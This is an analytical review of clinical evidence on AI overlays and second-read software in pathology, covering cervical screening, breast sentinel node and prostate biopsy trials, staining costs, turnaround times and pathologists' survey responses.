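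An accurate overlay can also protect hurried readers from some misses by quickly showing them tumour they might not have reached in time, though only where the software marks it. Song, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, had 12 trainee pathologists read 100 stomach slides with and without a one-hour limit. Under the limit, sensitivity fell by 16 percentage points among those who read on screen without AI, while the performance of those with AI changed less.

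### Evidence from cervical screening

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have used software to direct readers' attention for about two decades. Traditionally, a trained screener searches an entire slide of loose cells collected from the cervix. The ThinPrep Imaging System selects 22 fields of view, and the screener examines the whole slide only if something in those fields looks abnormal, as *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* explains. A competing system, FocalPoint, selects ten fields and ranks slides by risk, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*.

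When the screener clears a slide this way, nobody looks at the rest of the cells. The method therefore shows what can happen when readers look only at what the software has selected.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared both systems with manual reading in a randomised trial in Greater Manchester. In one group, every slide had both a manual and an automation-assisted reading, and the worse result determined the woman's care. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive for precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse. This was a loss of 6.3 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 79% to 73%. Productivity rose by 60% to 80%, but the researchers concluded that they could not justify introducing the systems, given the loss of sensitivity and uncertain cost-effectiveness.

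The software was much better at setting aside entire slides. FocalPoint labels the lowest-risk slides "no further review". Among routine samples, relying on this label would have missed fewer than 1% of the precancerous changes, so most of the lost sensitivity probably came from slides that people read. The software may have selected fields without the abnormal cells, or the screeners may have misjudged the cells they saw. Boredom may also have contributed, since the screeners found assisted reading monotonous, according to LabMedica's *manual cytology preferred to automatic method*.

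The software did better in other studies. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, reviewed 1,500 archived slides and found more abnormalities with the ThinPrep system than by hand. The increase was 83% for the mildest, most uncertain category and 20% for high-grade changes. High-grade changes are uncommon, so a 20% increase could mean only six cases instead of five. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a multicentre randomised crossover trial in which reading with newer deep learning software was more sensitive than manual reading, similarly specific and much faster. Image models improved greatly in the 15 years between the Manchester report and this trial, which is probably the main reason the results differ.

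Restricting attention to marked areas is likely to be riskier on tissue slides than on cervical cytology slides. Abnormal cervical cells are usually scattered among normal ones, so a reader who misses some may see others in another field. A lymph node may contain just one small tumor deposit. If the software does not mark it, correct marks elsewhere on the slide will not lead the pathologist to it.

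### How many slides would rule out rare misses

Even if Visiopharm's app had marked all 24 micrometastases in CONFIDENT-B, its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 12%. An app that misses 12% of micrometastases in the long run has a 0.88 chance of marking each one, so its chance of marking 24 in a row is 0.88 to the power of 24, or just under 5%. The usual statistical convention is to rule out a miss rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time.

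For a test with no misses, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of slides with tumour. The table gives exact limits, including some for tests with one miss.

| Slides or cases with tumour | Unmarked by the software | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 11.7% |
| 24 | 1 | 18.3% |
| 38 | 0 | 7.6% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

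The second row applies to CONFIDENT-B if the burned deposit counts as a miss. The third row applies to the LYNA experiment, where the software marked all 38 slides that contained micrometastases or macrometastases.

To rule out a miss rate of 1%, the software would have to mark 299 micrometastases without missing any. In CONFIDENT-B, 24 of the 190 specimens had micrometastases, so a hospital would need about 2,370 specimens to find that many. The trial took 32 weeks to enrol its 190 specimens, and at that pace the same hospital would need nearly eight years. Several hospitals could share the work, but they would need to include different scanners and stains, because a low miss rate in one laboratory does not guarantee the same rate in another.

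With the mix of cases in CONFIDENT-B, 1,000 specimens would include about 126 with micrometastases. The software would leave about one of these unmarked at a miss rate of 1%, and about 15 at a miss rate of 12%. Pathologists would find some of the unmarked micrometastases themselves, and IHC would reveal others.

Researchers can study pathologists' over-reliance on the overlay faster by deliberately deleting its marks than by waiting for the software to miss lesions on its own. If the software misses 1% of micrometastases, researchers would have to collect 5,000 to get 50 unmarked ones. If they deleted the marks themselves, they would need only 50.

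### Reading the whole slide before the software's result

One safeguard is to hide the software's result until the pathologist has searched the slide. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 as a supplement to the pathologist's review. Under the conditions of use, the pathologist examines all areas of the slide and decides on a diagnosis before switching on the output. If the pathologist has not diagnosed cancer but the software flags the slide, the pathologist looks again, starting at the software's crosshair. The instructions describe changing a diagnosis towards cancer but not away from it, so the pathologist should never withdraw a cancer diagnosis because the software did not flag the slide.

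Paige's reader study supports having pathologists make a diagnosis before they see the software's output. The FDA's figures for the average reader correspond to 2,448 readings in which the 16 pathologists initially diagnosed cancer or deferred the decision on a slide with cancer or ASAP. After seeing the output, they changed only 12 of these (about 0.5%) to "no cancer". They also changed 213 readings from "no cancer" to cancer or a deferral. Pathologists who have already diagnosed cancer seem unlikely to drop the diagnosis because the software has not flagged it.

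The FDA also created a category for similar software and published the rules for it as a federal regulation (Federal Register, 2023). The current text, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires the label to describe the software as an aid and to tell users to combine it with a "complete standard of care evaluation" of the slide. It does not require them to finish that evaluation before seeing the marks; that requirement comes from Paige's own conditions of use. The same regulation covers Galen Second Read, according to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab*.

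The regulation relies on testing and labelling to reduce false negatives, and it does not list over-reliance as a separate risk. A label can include an instruction to examine the whole slide, but it cannot ensure that pathologists search as carefully as they would without the software.

In Browning and colleagues' study, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering IHC. Because the software's result would follow, the pathologist recorded the biopsy as benign, expecting the software to flag the area if it needed staining. The software did flag it, and IHC led to a diagnosis of Grade Group 1 cancer. If the software had not flagged it, the report might have gone out as benign, even though the pathologist would have ordered IHC without the software. Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists continue to examine all the tissue and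 that hospitals monitor the software and adapt training and audits.

### Second reads and galleries

Second reads can catch cancers that pathologists have overlooked. In Browning and colleagues' study, pathologists first diagnosed 386 prostate cases alone, and the software's output then led them to change 21 of the diagnoses. Nineteen changes were to the grade, and two were from benign to cancer or ASAP. One of those two was the case above, in which the pathologist had already seen the suspicious area. A third hospital completed only 11 cases this way because the study required detailed data entry and a further review of many disagreements. A simpler second read in routine work would take less time, but it would still add a step to every case.

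Song and colleagues found two missed stomach cancers when they ran their model on three months of routine slides from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing. In one, a few cancer cells lay scattered beneath a normal-looking surface. Pathologists had missed them in the biopsy and found cancer only later, in tissue removed at surgery. In the other, the cancer cells looked normal. The model's heatmap marked the cancer cells in both.

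Of the 1,814 patients in this period, 179 had malignancies, so the two cancers were about 1% of the malignant cases. Finding them would mean checking many false alerts, because the model also flagged about one in five tumour-free slides. The research team included staff from the software company Thorough Images.

The original pathologists missed these cancers without the heatmap, so the two cases show what a second read might catch, not how pathologists behave with an overlay on. The model also missed some cancers. One closely resembled precancerous tissue, and another consisted of very few cells. The pathologists had trouble with similar kinds of tumour. If software and pathologists tend to miss the same cancers, a second read will catch fewer than it would if their misses were independent.

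The galleries that van Dooijeweert and colleagues want could help pathologists notice marks they would otherwise skip. A gallery would show the pathologist the yellow and orange outlines around the overlooked micrometastasis without a search through the slide. The Genius system for cervical screening already displays cells in a tiled gallery, and the Utrecht team has a gallery for dividing cells, but neither shows whether pathologists would catch more metastases this way.

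Small pictures can also make some cells harder to judge. Song and colleagues found that pathologists who could switch between low and high magnification were better than the team's model at recognising certain cancer look-alikes, such as leaked mucus. A gallery should therefore let the pathologist jump from each picture to its place on the slide. A gallery also makes it easy to finish a case without opening the slide, as screeners do when the 22 selected fields look normal, so a laboratory that introduces one would still need to require pathologists to search the unmarked tissue.

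## Trials and routine use in hospitals

In a hospital, a pathologist who is unsure about a slide can order a stain or ask a colleague before signing the report. An overlay may change how often pathologists do this more than it changes the final diagnosis. The main hospital studies, two from Utrecht and one from three English hospitals, therefore counted stains and hours as well as tumours found.

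### Two weeks with the overlay, two weeks without

The CONFIDENT-B trial ran at the University Medical Center Utrecht from September 2022 to May 2023. It covered 190 sentinel node specimens from 182 patients, with all the sentinel nodes from one side of the body counted as one specimen. Five breast pathologists took part, and one of them read just over half of the specimens. They alternated between two weeks with Visiopharm's app and two weeks without it. The assisted arm had 100 specimens and the control arm had 90. The researchers did not randomise individual specimens because the pathologists thought switching from case to case was impractical in a busy laboratory.

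In both arms, the laboratory did IHC on every specimen in which the pathologist saw no tumour on the H&E slides. This protected the patients and gave the trial a reference standard. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, the Utrecht team's account of its plans, describes obtaining such a standard as a major challenge in this kind of research. When a pathologist reported a metastasis from the H&E slides, the laboratory did not do IHC to confirm it, so the trial could not measure false positives.

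### A relative risk of 0.907 or 0.680

The main outcome was the share of specimens with metastases for which the pathologist needed IHC to find the tumour. IHC was done whenever the pathologist saw no tumour on H&E, so this equals the share that pathologists missed on H&E, or 100% minus their sensitivity.

Assisted pathologists needed IHC for 10 of 25 such specimens (40%) and unassisted pathologists for 15 of 34 (44%). The ratio of these shares, the relative risk, was 0.907, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.467 to 1.654. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about half to an increase of about two thirds.

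Van Dooijeweert and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.680, with an interval from 0.347 to 0.878, after adjusting for the size of the metastases. The paper's abstract gives this statistically significant result but does not mention that the raw comparison found almost no difference.

The adjustment was reasonable. The researchers say they had identified size in advance as a possible source of bias, and Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues had also planned adjusted relative risks for the companion trial on prostate biopsies, which they outline in *The CONFIDENT-P trial*. The separate results for each size of metastasis show how much the adjustment matters.

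### Adjusting for the mix of metastases

The table shows how many specimens with metastases the pathologists recognised on the H&E slides.

| Largest deposit | With overlay | Without overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 3 of 11 (27%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Micrometastasis | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Macrometastasis | 4 of 4 (100%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| All | 15 of 25 (60%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |

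The assisted pathologists did better with every size of deposit, but their overall sensitivity was only four percentage points higher because they had a harder set of specimens. Isolated tumour cells, which are the hardest to see, made up 44% of the positive specimens in the assisted arm and 21% in the control arm. Macrometastases made up 16% and 38%, respectively.

A fairer comparison applies each arm's detection rates to the same mix, here all 59 positive specimens in the trial.

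| Largest deposit | Specimens in both arms | Expected finds with overlay | Expected finds without overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 18 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Micrometastasis | 24 | 19.2 | 12.0 |
| Macrometastasis | 17 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| All | 59 | 41.1 (70%) | 27.7 (47%) |

On the same mix, the difference grows from 4 to 23 percentage points. More than a third of the additional detections are isolated tumour cells, which usually don't affect treatment. Excluding them, the expected sensitivity is 88% with the overlay and 68% without it.

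This calculation corrects for the uneven mix but not for the small number of cases. The assisted rate of 80% for micrometastases comes from ten specimens, and the unassisted rate of 50% comes from fourteen. If the overlay made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. If the assisted pathologists had missed one more micrometastasis and the unassisted pathologists had found one more, the rates would have been 70% and 57%. A trial would need about 39 micrometastases in each arm to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between 80% and 50%. At the rate micrometastases occurred in the Utrecht specimens, that would require roughly 620 specimens, more than three times as many as CONFIDENT-B had.

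The unassisted rate is also low for breast specialists, considering that the general pathologists in the LYNA experiment recognised 83% of micrometastases without an overlay. The Utrecht pathologists knew that a stain would follow if they saw nothing, and may have relied on it to find the smallest deposits. In a laboratory without routine IHC, pathologists might search harder from the start, and the overlay would then help less.

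### Twenty-seven stopwatch measurements

During a few weeks of the trial, a researcher sat beside two of the pathologists and timed 27 specimens with a stopwatch. The pathologists took 39% less time to read a specimen's H&E slides with the overlay (3 minutes 41 seconds) than without it (6 minutes 4 seconds). The specimens read with the overlay had more slides, 11.7 on average against 7.5, so the percentage reduction in time per slide was larger.

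One pathologist accounted for 23 of the 27 measurements, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. That pathologist also knew when the stopwatch was running and whether the overlay was on. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues add that pathologists might examine the H&E slides more carefully if no IHC stains were to follow, which could have affected the timings.

The assisted time is surprisingly short given the number of marks. At the trial's average of 10.5 marks per slide, 11.7 slides would have about 123 marks. In 3 minutes 41 seconds, a pathologist would have less than two seconds for each mark, even if they looked at nothing else. The timed specimens may have had fewer marks than average, or the pathologists may have stopped early after finding an obvious metastasis. Otherwise, they must have spent very little time on unmarked tissue.

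### What the saved stains were worth

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimated that the whole trial would have cost €36,450 if every pathologist had worked at the unassisted rates. Actual spending was €33,275, and they report a saving of about €3,000. A simple count of stains would have made the overlay look wasteful because the assisted arm happened to have more tumour-free specimens. Its pathologists saw no tumour on H&E in 85 of 100 specimens, compared with 71 of 90 in the control arm.

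Part of that saving comes from rounding. The estimate corresponds to 162 specimens with nine stains each at €25 per stain, whereas the laboratory stained 154 specimens with an average of 8.7 stains each. At nine stains per specimen in both cases, staining eight fewer specimens would save €1,800.

The saving also excludes the price of the software. The hospital bought the app as part of a package and could not give a separate price, but companies had informally suggested €1 to €3 per image. For the roughly 945 slides in the assisted arm, that would be €945 to €2,835. The app might pay for itself at the lower price, but the higher price would use up the whole saving.

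Most spending on stains goes on nodes without tumour, and an overlay cannot reduce that cost while laboratories stain every node that looks clear. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues expect savings of €1,500 to €3,500 per 100 specimens under that rule, depending on how a laboratory prepares its slides. They estimate savings of €7,500 to €12,500 if laboratories stain clear-looking nodes only in patients treated before surgery, but other patients would then lose the check that kept patients safe during the trial.

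### CONFIDENT-P and the rule for ordering stains

The companion trial, CONFIDENT-P, used the same alternating design for prostate biopsies. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports on 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. In the assisted arm, pathologists read the H&E slides with Paige's detection software. They ordered IHC when they felt they needed it and for every slide that looked free of cancer.

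The relative risk of using immunohistochemistry (IHC) was 0.55 per patient with cancer and 0.41 per slide with cancer, and both reductions were statistically significant. The hospital saved €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each.

These reductions are larger than those in the breast trial, but the prostate trial's two arms had different rules for ordering stains. According to ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), the public registry entry for both trials, the laboratory routinely stained all prostate biopsies in the control arm. The control rate would then be 100% by design, and a relative risk of 0.55 would mean only that assisted pathologists used IHC for 55% of the patients with cancer.

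Pathologists without the software would also use fewer stains if they could order them only when needed. At the three English hospitals described below, unassisted pathologists requested IHC for 26% to 40% of all prostate cases. CONFIDENT-P is good evidence that a laboratory using the software can stop staining every biopsy, but it does not show how much of the reduction in staining depends on the software. The trial's original outline had a fairer comparison, in which control pathologists would also order IHC only for doubtful or apparently clear biopsies.

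The software did not save time. Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per H&E slide with it and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those in the control arm also had the stained slides, which may have helped them diagnose the H&E slides sooner. Flach (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Improving prostate cancer detection and grading using novel digital technologies* includes the trial, interprets the result as a sign that the software needs to work better with existing laboratory systems. Pathologists were confident or highly confident of their diagnoses in 80% of assessments with the software, compared with 56% in the control arm. The registry entry lists Paige as one of the funders.

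### Articulate Pro in three English hospitals

In Articulate Pro, a much larger study, Browning and colleagues followed 1,613 prostate cases at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol over about two years from June 2022. The pathologists, all specialists in urological pathology, used Paige's software, including its grading module, in 1,049 of the cases. Browning and colleagues label the hospitals A, B and C but do not identify which is which.

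| Phase | Cases | Use of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 564 | None |
| Pilot | 48 | After the pathologist's own diagnosis |
| Second read | 397 | After the pathologist's own diagnosis |
| Concurrent read | 604 | Available from the start |

The researchers used the second-read phase to identify which diagnoses the software changed, and compared stains and turnaround between the baseline and concurrent phases. They analysed 386 of the 397 second-read cases, leaving out the few from hospital C. Of the 1,660 cases entered in the study, they excluded 14 because of a problem with the AI platform and 33 for other reasons.

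### Twenty-one changed reports

In the second-read phase, if the pathologist and the software disagreed about whether the patient had cancer or ASAP, or about the highest Grade Group, the pathologist had to resolve the difference with IHC or a colleague's opinion. The researchers did not count a disagreement between Grade Groups 4 and 5, because it seldom affects treatment.

The rules required such a review in 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose to have one in 16 more. These 158 reviews led to changes in 21 reports (5.4% of all cases), or about one report for every seven or eight reviews.

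Of the 19 changes to the grade, 12 raised it and seven lowered it. The final grade matched the software's in only nine. In the other ten, it was nearly always the grade the colleague had chosen. In two cases, the software suggested a higher grade than the first pathologist had given, and the final grade was lower than both.

The software therefore often helped by prompting a second opinion rather than by supplying the right grade. Experts frequently disagree about grades, so some of these reports would probably have changed if a colleague had reviewed them for any other reason. To measure the software's own contribution, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of cases that a colleague reviewed without a disagreement prompting the review.

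Boards of pathologists and cancer doctors at the two hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care:

| First report | Final report | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Regular checks became an option, but the patient had treatment |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment became more likely |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Regular checks were no longer on offer |
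| Benign | Grade Group 1 | The patient began regular checks for cancer |
| Benign | ASAP | Doctors would repeat the biopsy more readily |

Five in 386 is 1.3%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3%. Browning and colleagues estimate that the software could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 of the 70,000 to 100,000 men who have prostate biopsies in the UK each year. At a rate of 1.3% of men biopsied, roughly 900 to 1,300 of these changes might affect care. The benefit could be greater among general pathologists, who report most prostate biopsies and gained more than specialists in Paige's reader study. It could also be smaller than estimated, because the study did not follow patients to see whether the changed reports led to better outcomes.

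### The focus left for the software

The pathologist who made the new diagnosis of Grade Group 1 cancer had already noticed a tiny focus but had not ordered immunohistochemistry because the software's output was coming.

The study counts this as a report that changed with AI assistance, although the pathologist would have ordered the stain if no AI output had been expected. It is one of only two cases in which the second read changed a benign report to cancer or ASAP, so it accounts for half of the apparent gain in detection.

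In a second-read study, a pathologist's first diagnosis is not always the one they would have signed without software. If pathologists wait for the software's output to resolve their doubts, the software gets credit for finding lesions they had already noticed. Browning and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that AI catches cancers that pathologists missed.

### Fewer stains at all three hospitals, faster reports at one

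The next table compares the baseline with the concurrent phase. Turnaround is the time from the biopsy's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report. The last column adjusts for differences in diagnosis.

| Hospital | Cases with IHC requests | Mean turnaround | Adjusted change in turnaround (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% → 24.1% | 163 → 131 hours | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
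| B | 25.7% → 14.0% | 134 → 140 hours | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| C | 40.0% → 20.7% | 303 → 274 hours | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

The share of cases with IHC requests fell by 38% to 48%, a statistically significant reduction at every hospital. The paper's adjusted odds ratios, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33, can make the fall look larger than it was, because odds fall proportionally more than shares do.

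A reduction of this size is plausible. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model on 510 archived slides for which pathologists had needed immunohistochemical stains. Used alone, the model could have avoided 21% to 44% of the stains, depending on the laboratory, without missing any of the 250 slides with cancer.

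Blilie and colleagues stress that ordering immunohistochemistry (IHC) is a matter of judgement, and that some pathologists use it as a safety net even when they hardly suspect cancer. Requests can therefore fall because habits or staff change. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists in the concurrent phase had taken part in the baseline. The pathologists at A and B stayed the same, so turnover cannot explain the fall there, but they knew they were in a study of how AI affects their work.

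Using fewer stains is safe only if the omitted ones would not have revealed cancer. The share of cases reported as cancer did not fall at any of the three hospitals, which is reassuring. But if pathologists had missed six cancers among the 604 concurrent cases, the drop would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between patient groups.

The evidence on turnaround time is weaker. Only hospital A had a statistically significant reduction. Hospital C's reduction was similar in size, but it had too few cases to rule out chance. At hospital B, a second pathologist routinely checks every case, and the department times its reports for the treatment-planning meeting, so faster reading would hardly affect when a report goes out.

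Even at hospital A, the avoided stains probably explain only part of the 30 hours. About 15 fewer cases in every 100 needed IHC, so even if each avoided request had saved three full days, the average turnaround would have fallen by only 11 hours. The time from the pathologist receiving a case to signing it fell by 24.7 hours, so most of the change happened after the slides had left the laboratory. All four pathologists became faster. They may have hesitated less with the software. They may also have had a lighter workload or a better routine by then, since the whole second-read phase lay between the two periods.

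Hospital A had also connected the software directly to its laboratory's computer system, so hospitals without such a connection may save less time. Browning and colleagues suggest that a one-day reduction across the NHS could spare patients a total of 100,000 days of waiting. That would require other hospitals to roughly match hospital A's results, which hospital B did not do.

### A reference standard that includes the software

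Because the final report served as the reference standard, any mistake that the software and the pathologist shared counted as correct.

At hospital A, the software appeared to clear 59% of the benign cases in the second-read phase (23 of 39) and 90% in the concurrent phase (60 of 67), although the software had not changed. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The later cases may have been easier. Pathologists who see a flag from the start may also be more inclined to report something suspicious, which would make a false alert look correct.

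The researchers decided against having an independent panel diagnose every case because it would have delayed reports. A panel could now review the stored slides without delaying any diagnosis. Until one does, the evidence on missed cancers does not fully support the title of the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026).

Paige staff were among the authors, but the paper says they took no part in the analysis. Tempus, the American company that now offers the software, has publicised the results, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy*. At least two of the three hospitals have adopted AI-assisted prostate diagnosis for the long term.

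### More frequent grade changes in two Dutch hospitals

Another study of Paige's software in daily practice, *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), found more changes. It covers 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals in the first half of 2025. One of three specialists assessed each biopsy entry (a case could have several), first alone and then again after looking at the software's output. The two grades differed in 30 of the 182 entries with tumour, or 16.5%.

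The English rate of 5.4% is lower partly because the researchers counted changes differently. They looked only at the highest grade in each case, ignored disagreements between Grade Groups 4 and 5, and usually required a stain or a colleague's opinion before a report changed. The Dutch specialists could change a grade as soon as they saw the AI output.

Eleven of the 30 Dutch changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, where a change can decide whether a man is offered treatment. None of the 19 grade changes in the English second-read phase crossed that boundary. The software had little effect on detection. The specialists' two assessments agreed on whether tumour was present in 279 of 283 entries, and the other four involved only Grade Group 1 cancer.

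The paper suggests that the software may make patient care more accurate, but the study used the pathologist's own unassisted grade as the reference standard. Because every change counts as a departure from that standard, the study cannot show which of the 30 changes were improvements.

### Randomised trials under way

Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, reviewed 2,892 papers and placed prostate pathology among the uses of AI closest to being introduced in hospitals under supervision. They also cautioned that faster reading and smoother workflow do not prove that patients benefit.

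Randomising cases would prevent the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison and, with enough cases, make an uneven mix like the one in Utrecht unlikely. Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China, has registered two randomised trials in which pathologists work with or without a general-purpose pathology model. The first, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*, began in November 2025 with a planned enrolment of 1,000. The hospital expects to finish collecting data for its main outcome in June 2027. The second will compare AI-assisted with independent slide reading across many diseases, according to a copy of the registry record, Veeva's *AI models in clinical pathology diagnosis*. It had not begun enrolling in February 2026. Its planned end is December 2029, according to another copy of the record (Syfrah, 2026).

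In the second trial, the model will predict a result for each case, and pathologists in the AI group must use that prediction, so the trial tests suggested diagnoses more than marks on the slide. Its main outcome is diagnostic accuracy, with reading time and confidence as secondary measures, so it may not answer the question about stains that the Utrecht and English hospitals set out to study.

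## What pathologists report about the overlays

Several research teams also asked their pathologists what they thought of the software. The answers help show whether pathologists would accept an overlay, which parts they use and what worries them. They are poor evidence of accuracy, because pathologists seldom learn which of their diagnoses were wrong, and of how much they rely on the overlay, because people do not always notice when advice has swayed them.

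The surveyed groups were small. Fourteen readers answered the questionnaire in the Radboud grading experiment, eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey in Articulate Pro, and four answered in CONFIDENT-B. Even if eight pathologists chosen at random all agreed with a statement, up to 31% of the profession might not.

Browning and colleagues describe their participants as a self-selected group with an interest in AI, and five of the six who answered the opening survey had more than 16 years' experience. Bulten and colleagues invited pathologists who had already taken part in a study of automated grading. Pathologists who dislike such software are less likely to volunteer, so approval would probably be lower in a hospital that introduced it for all its pathologists.

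### Outlines before grades

In the Radboud experiment, 11 of the 14 readers said they had used the system's feedback. The panel rated the coloured outlines as the most useful part and the suggested Grade Group as the least useful. Bulten and colleagues point out that the Grade Group added nothing new because it follows directly from the Gleason score, which was also on the screen. Another likely reason is that a pathologist can check an outline by looking at the gland inside it, while a grade alone doesn't show where to look.

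*xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool built to make a suggested grade easier to check. The tool grades meningioma, a common brain tumour, using eight criteria such as the mitotic count and the presence of dead tissue. The pathologist first sees the suggested grade, with an arrow to the criterion that contributed most. Clicking on a criterion shows pictures of the evidence, and clicking on a picture opens that spot on the slide. For a suspected dividing cell, the tool also shows a probability, a confidence level and a small heatmap. The pathologist can accept or reject each piece of evidence, and the tool updates the grade.

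Twelve pathology professionals from three medical centres, eight of them residents, tried the xPath tool and an ordinary slide viewer. All 12 preferred xPath, nine of them "totally". They rated it 5.6 out of 7 for explainability, and 5.8 and 6.0 on two questions about trust. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath and 7 of 12 with the ordinary viewer. If those 32 results were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence that they preferred xPath is much stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate.

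The high trust ratings are also weak evidence that the tool deserved trust. In a separate technical test, its estimates of the Ki-67 index, the share of cells that an antibody stain marks as growing, were off by 29% on average. The participants were comparing the researchers' own invention with an off-the-shelf product, which may have made their ratings more generous.

### Improvement that readers did not expect

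Only two of the 14 Radboud readers thought the AI had improved their grading. Three others thought they had done better because they were more used to the viewer, eight expected no gain from the AI, and one expected to have done somewhat worse. Yet nine of the 14 moved closer to the reference standard, and the panel's median kappa rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

The readers had little basis for judging the overlay's effect because nobody told them their scores from either round. Their doubts may be justified, since the assisted round came second and practice may have contributed to the gain. But if a hospital had asked these pathologists whether the overlay improved their grading, most would have said no, including some whose grading had improved.

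The three readers who said they had not used the feedback may have made a reasonable choice, since they seem to have needed it less than most. Without them, the panel's unassisted median falls from 0.799 to 0.754, which is possible only if at least two of the three were in the better half of the panel.

Most of the panel also said the AI made grading faster, but Bulten and colleagues did not time the grading. In the CONFIDENT-P trial, pathologists using Paige's software were more often confident of their diagnoses but were not faster.

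### Slides that felt easier

In the LYNA experiment, Steiner and colleagues had the six pathologists rate how easily they had reached the diagnosis after each slide. This "obviousness score" ran from 0 to 100, with 100 as the easiest. The pathologists were asked to rank each slide against the last 100 breast cancer lymph node cases they had read.

| Slides | Mean score without overlay | Mean score with overlay |
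|---|---|---|
| Tumour-free | 67.5 | 72.0 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| Micrometastasis | 63.1 | 83.6 |
| Macrometastasis | 90.1 | 93.1 |

The pathologists found the diagnosis significantly easier with the overlay only on slides with micrometastases. This fits the other results, because the overlay also saved the most time and improved sensitivity on those slides. On tumour-free slides, they were 19% faster with the overlay but did not find the diagnosis significantly easier, possibly because they still had to decide when to stop searching, and the overlay shortened the search without making that decision feel safer.

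The scores varied considerably between pathologists and averaged about 75. If the pathologists had truly ranked each slide against ordinary cases, an ordinary mix of slides should have averaged around 50, so they probably used the scale as a loose rating of ease. This matters little when comparing the same slides with and without the overlay, but a score of 84 does not mean that a slide was easier than 84 out of 100 hospital cases.

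A slide can also feel easy when the diagnosis is wrong. A pathologist who quickly dismisses an outlined tumour as normal tissue may give that slide a high score.

The four pathologists who used Visiopharm's app in CONFIDENT-B rated it on a scale of 1 to 5. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues report averages of 4.75 for ease of use, 4.75 for confidence in using it, 4.5 for saving time, 4.5 for wanting to continue and 4.25 for making the work more enjoyable. Trust in the output was lower. Three pathologists agreed that they trusted it, and one was neutral. With four respondents, one person changing a rating by one point changes the average by 0.25, so the differences between these scores mean little.

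Only the pathologists can report their enjoyment, which matters in a job that involves hours of searching clear nodes. Their ratings of ease of use are harder to interpret. They rated the app as very easy to use, but van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider its display too slow for long lists of marks. The users may have meant that the app was simple to operate, or they may not have minded the delay.

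### Opinions and measurements in Articulate Pro

Articulate Pro allows the most direct comparison between pathologists' opinions and their measured work, because Browning and colleagues surveyed the same pathologists whose work they measured. By the final survey, all eight respondents had used Paige's software to report at least 50 prostate biopsies. All eight said they would use it if it were available, and seven said they would use it for every case.

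| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could save reporting time | 6 | Not given | Not given | Turnaround fell significantly at one of three hospitals |
| The AI might reduce IHC requests | 1 | 6 | Not given | Requests fell at all three hospitals |
| The AI might lead to more second opinions | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8.3% of cases before and 5.7% after at hospital A, which could be chance |
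| The AI's grade matched their own in most cases | 6 | Not given | Not given | Same Grade Group in 63% of cancers at one hospital and 51% at another |

The pathologists' answers about IHC differ most from the measurements. One explanation is that the change was hard for an individual pathologist to notice. Those who answered the opening survey reported 11 to 30 prostate biopsies a month. For someone with 20 cases a month at hospital A, the number with stains would have fallen from about eight to five, over many months in which it would have varied anyway. The pathologists may also have attributed the drop to something other than the software, and the study's before-and-after design cannot rule out other causes.

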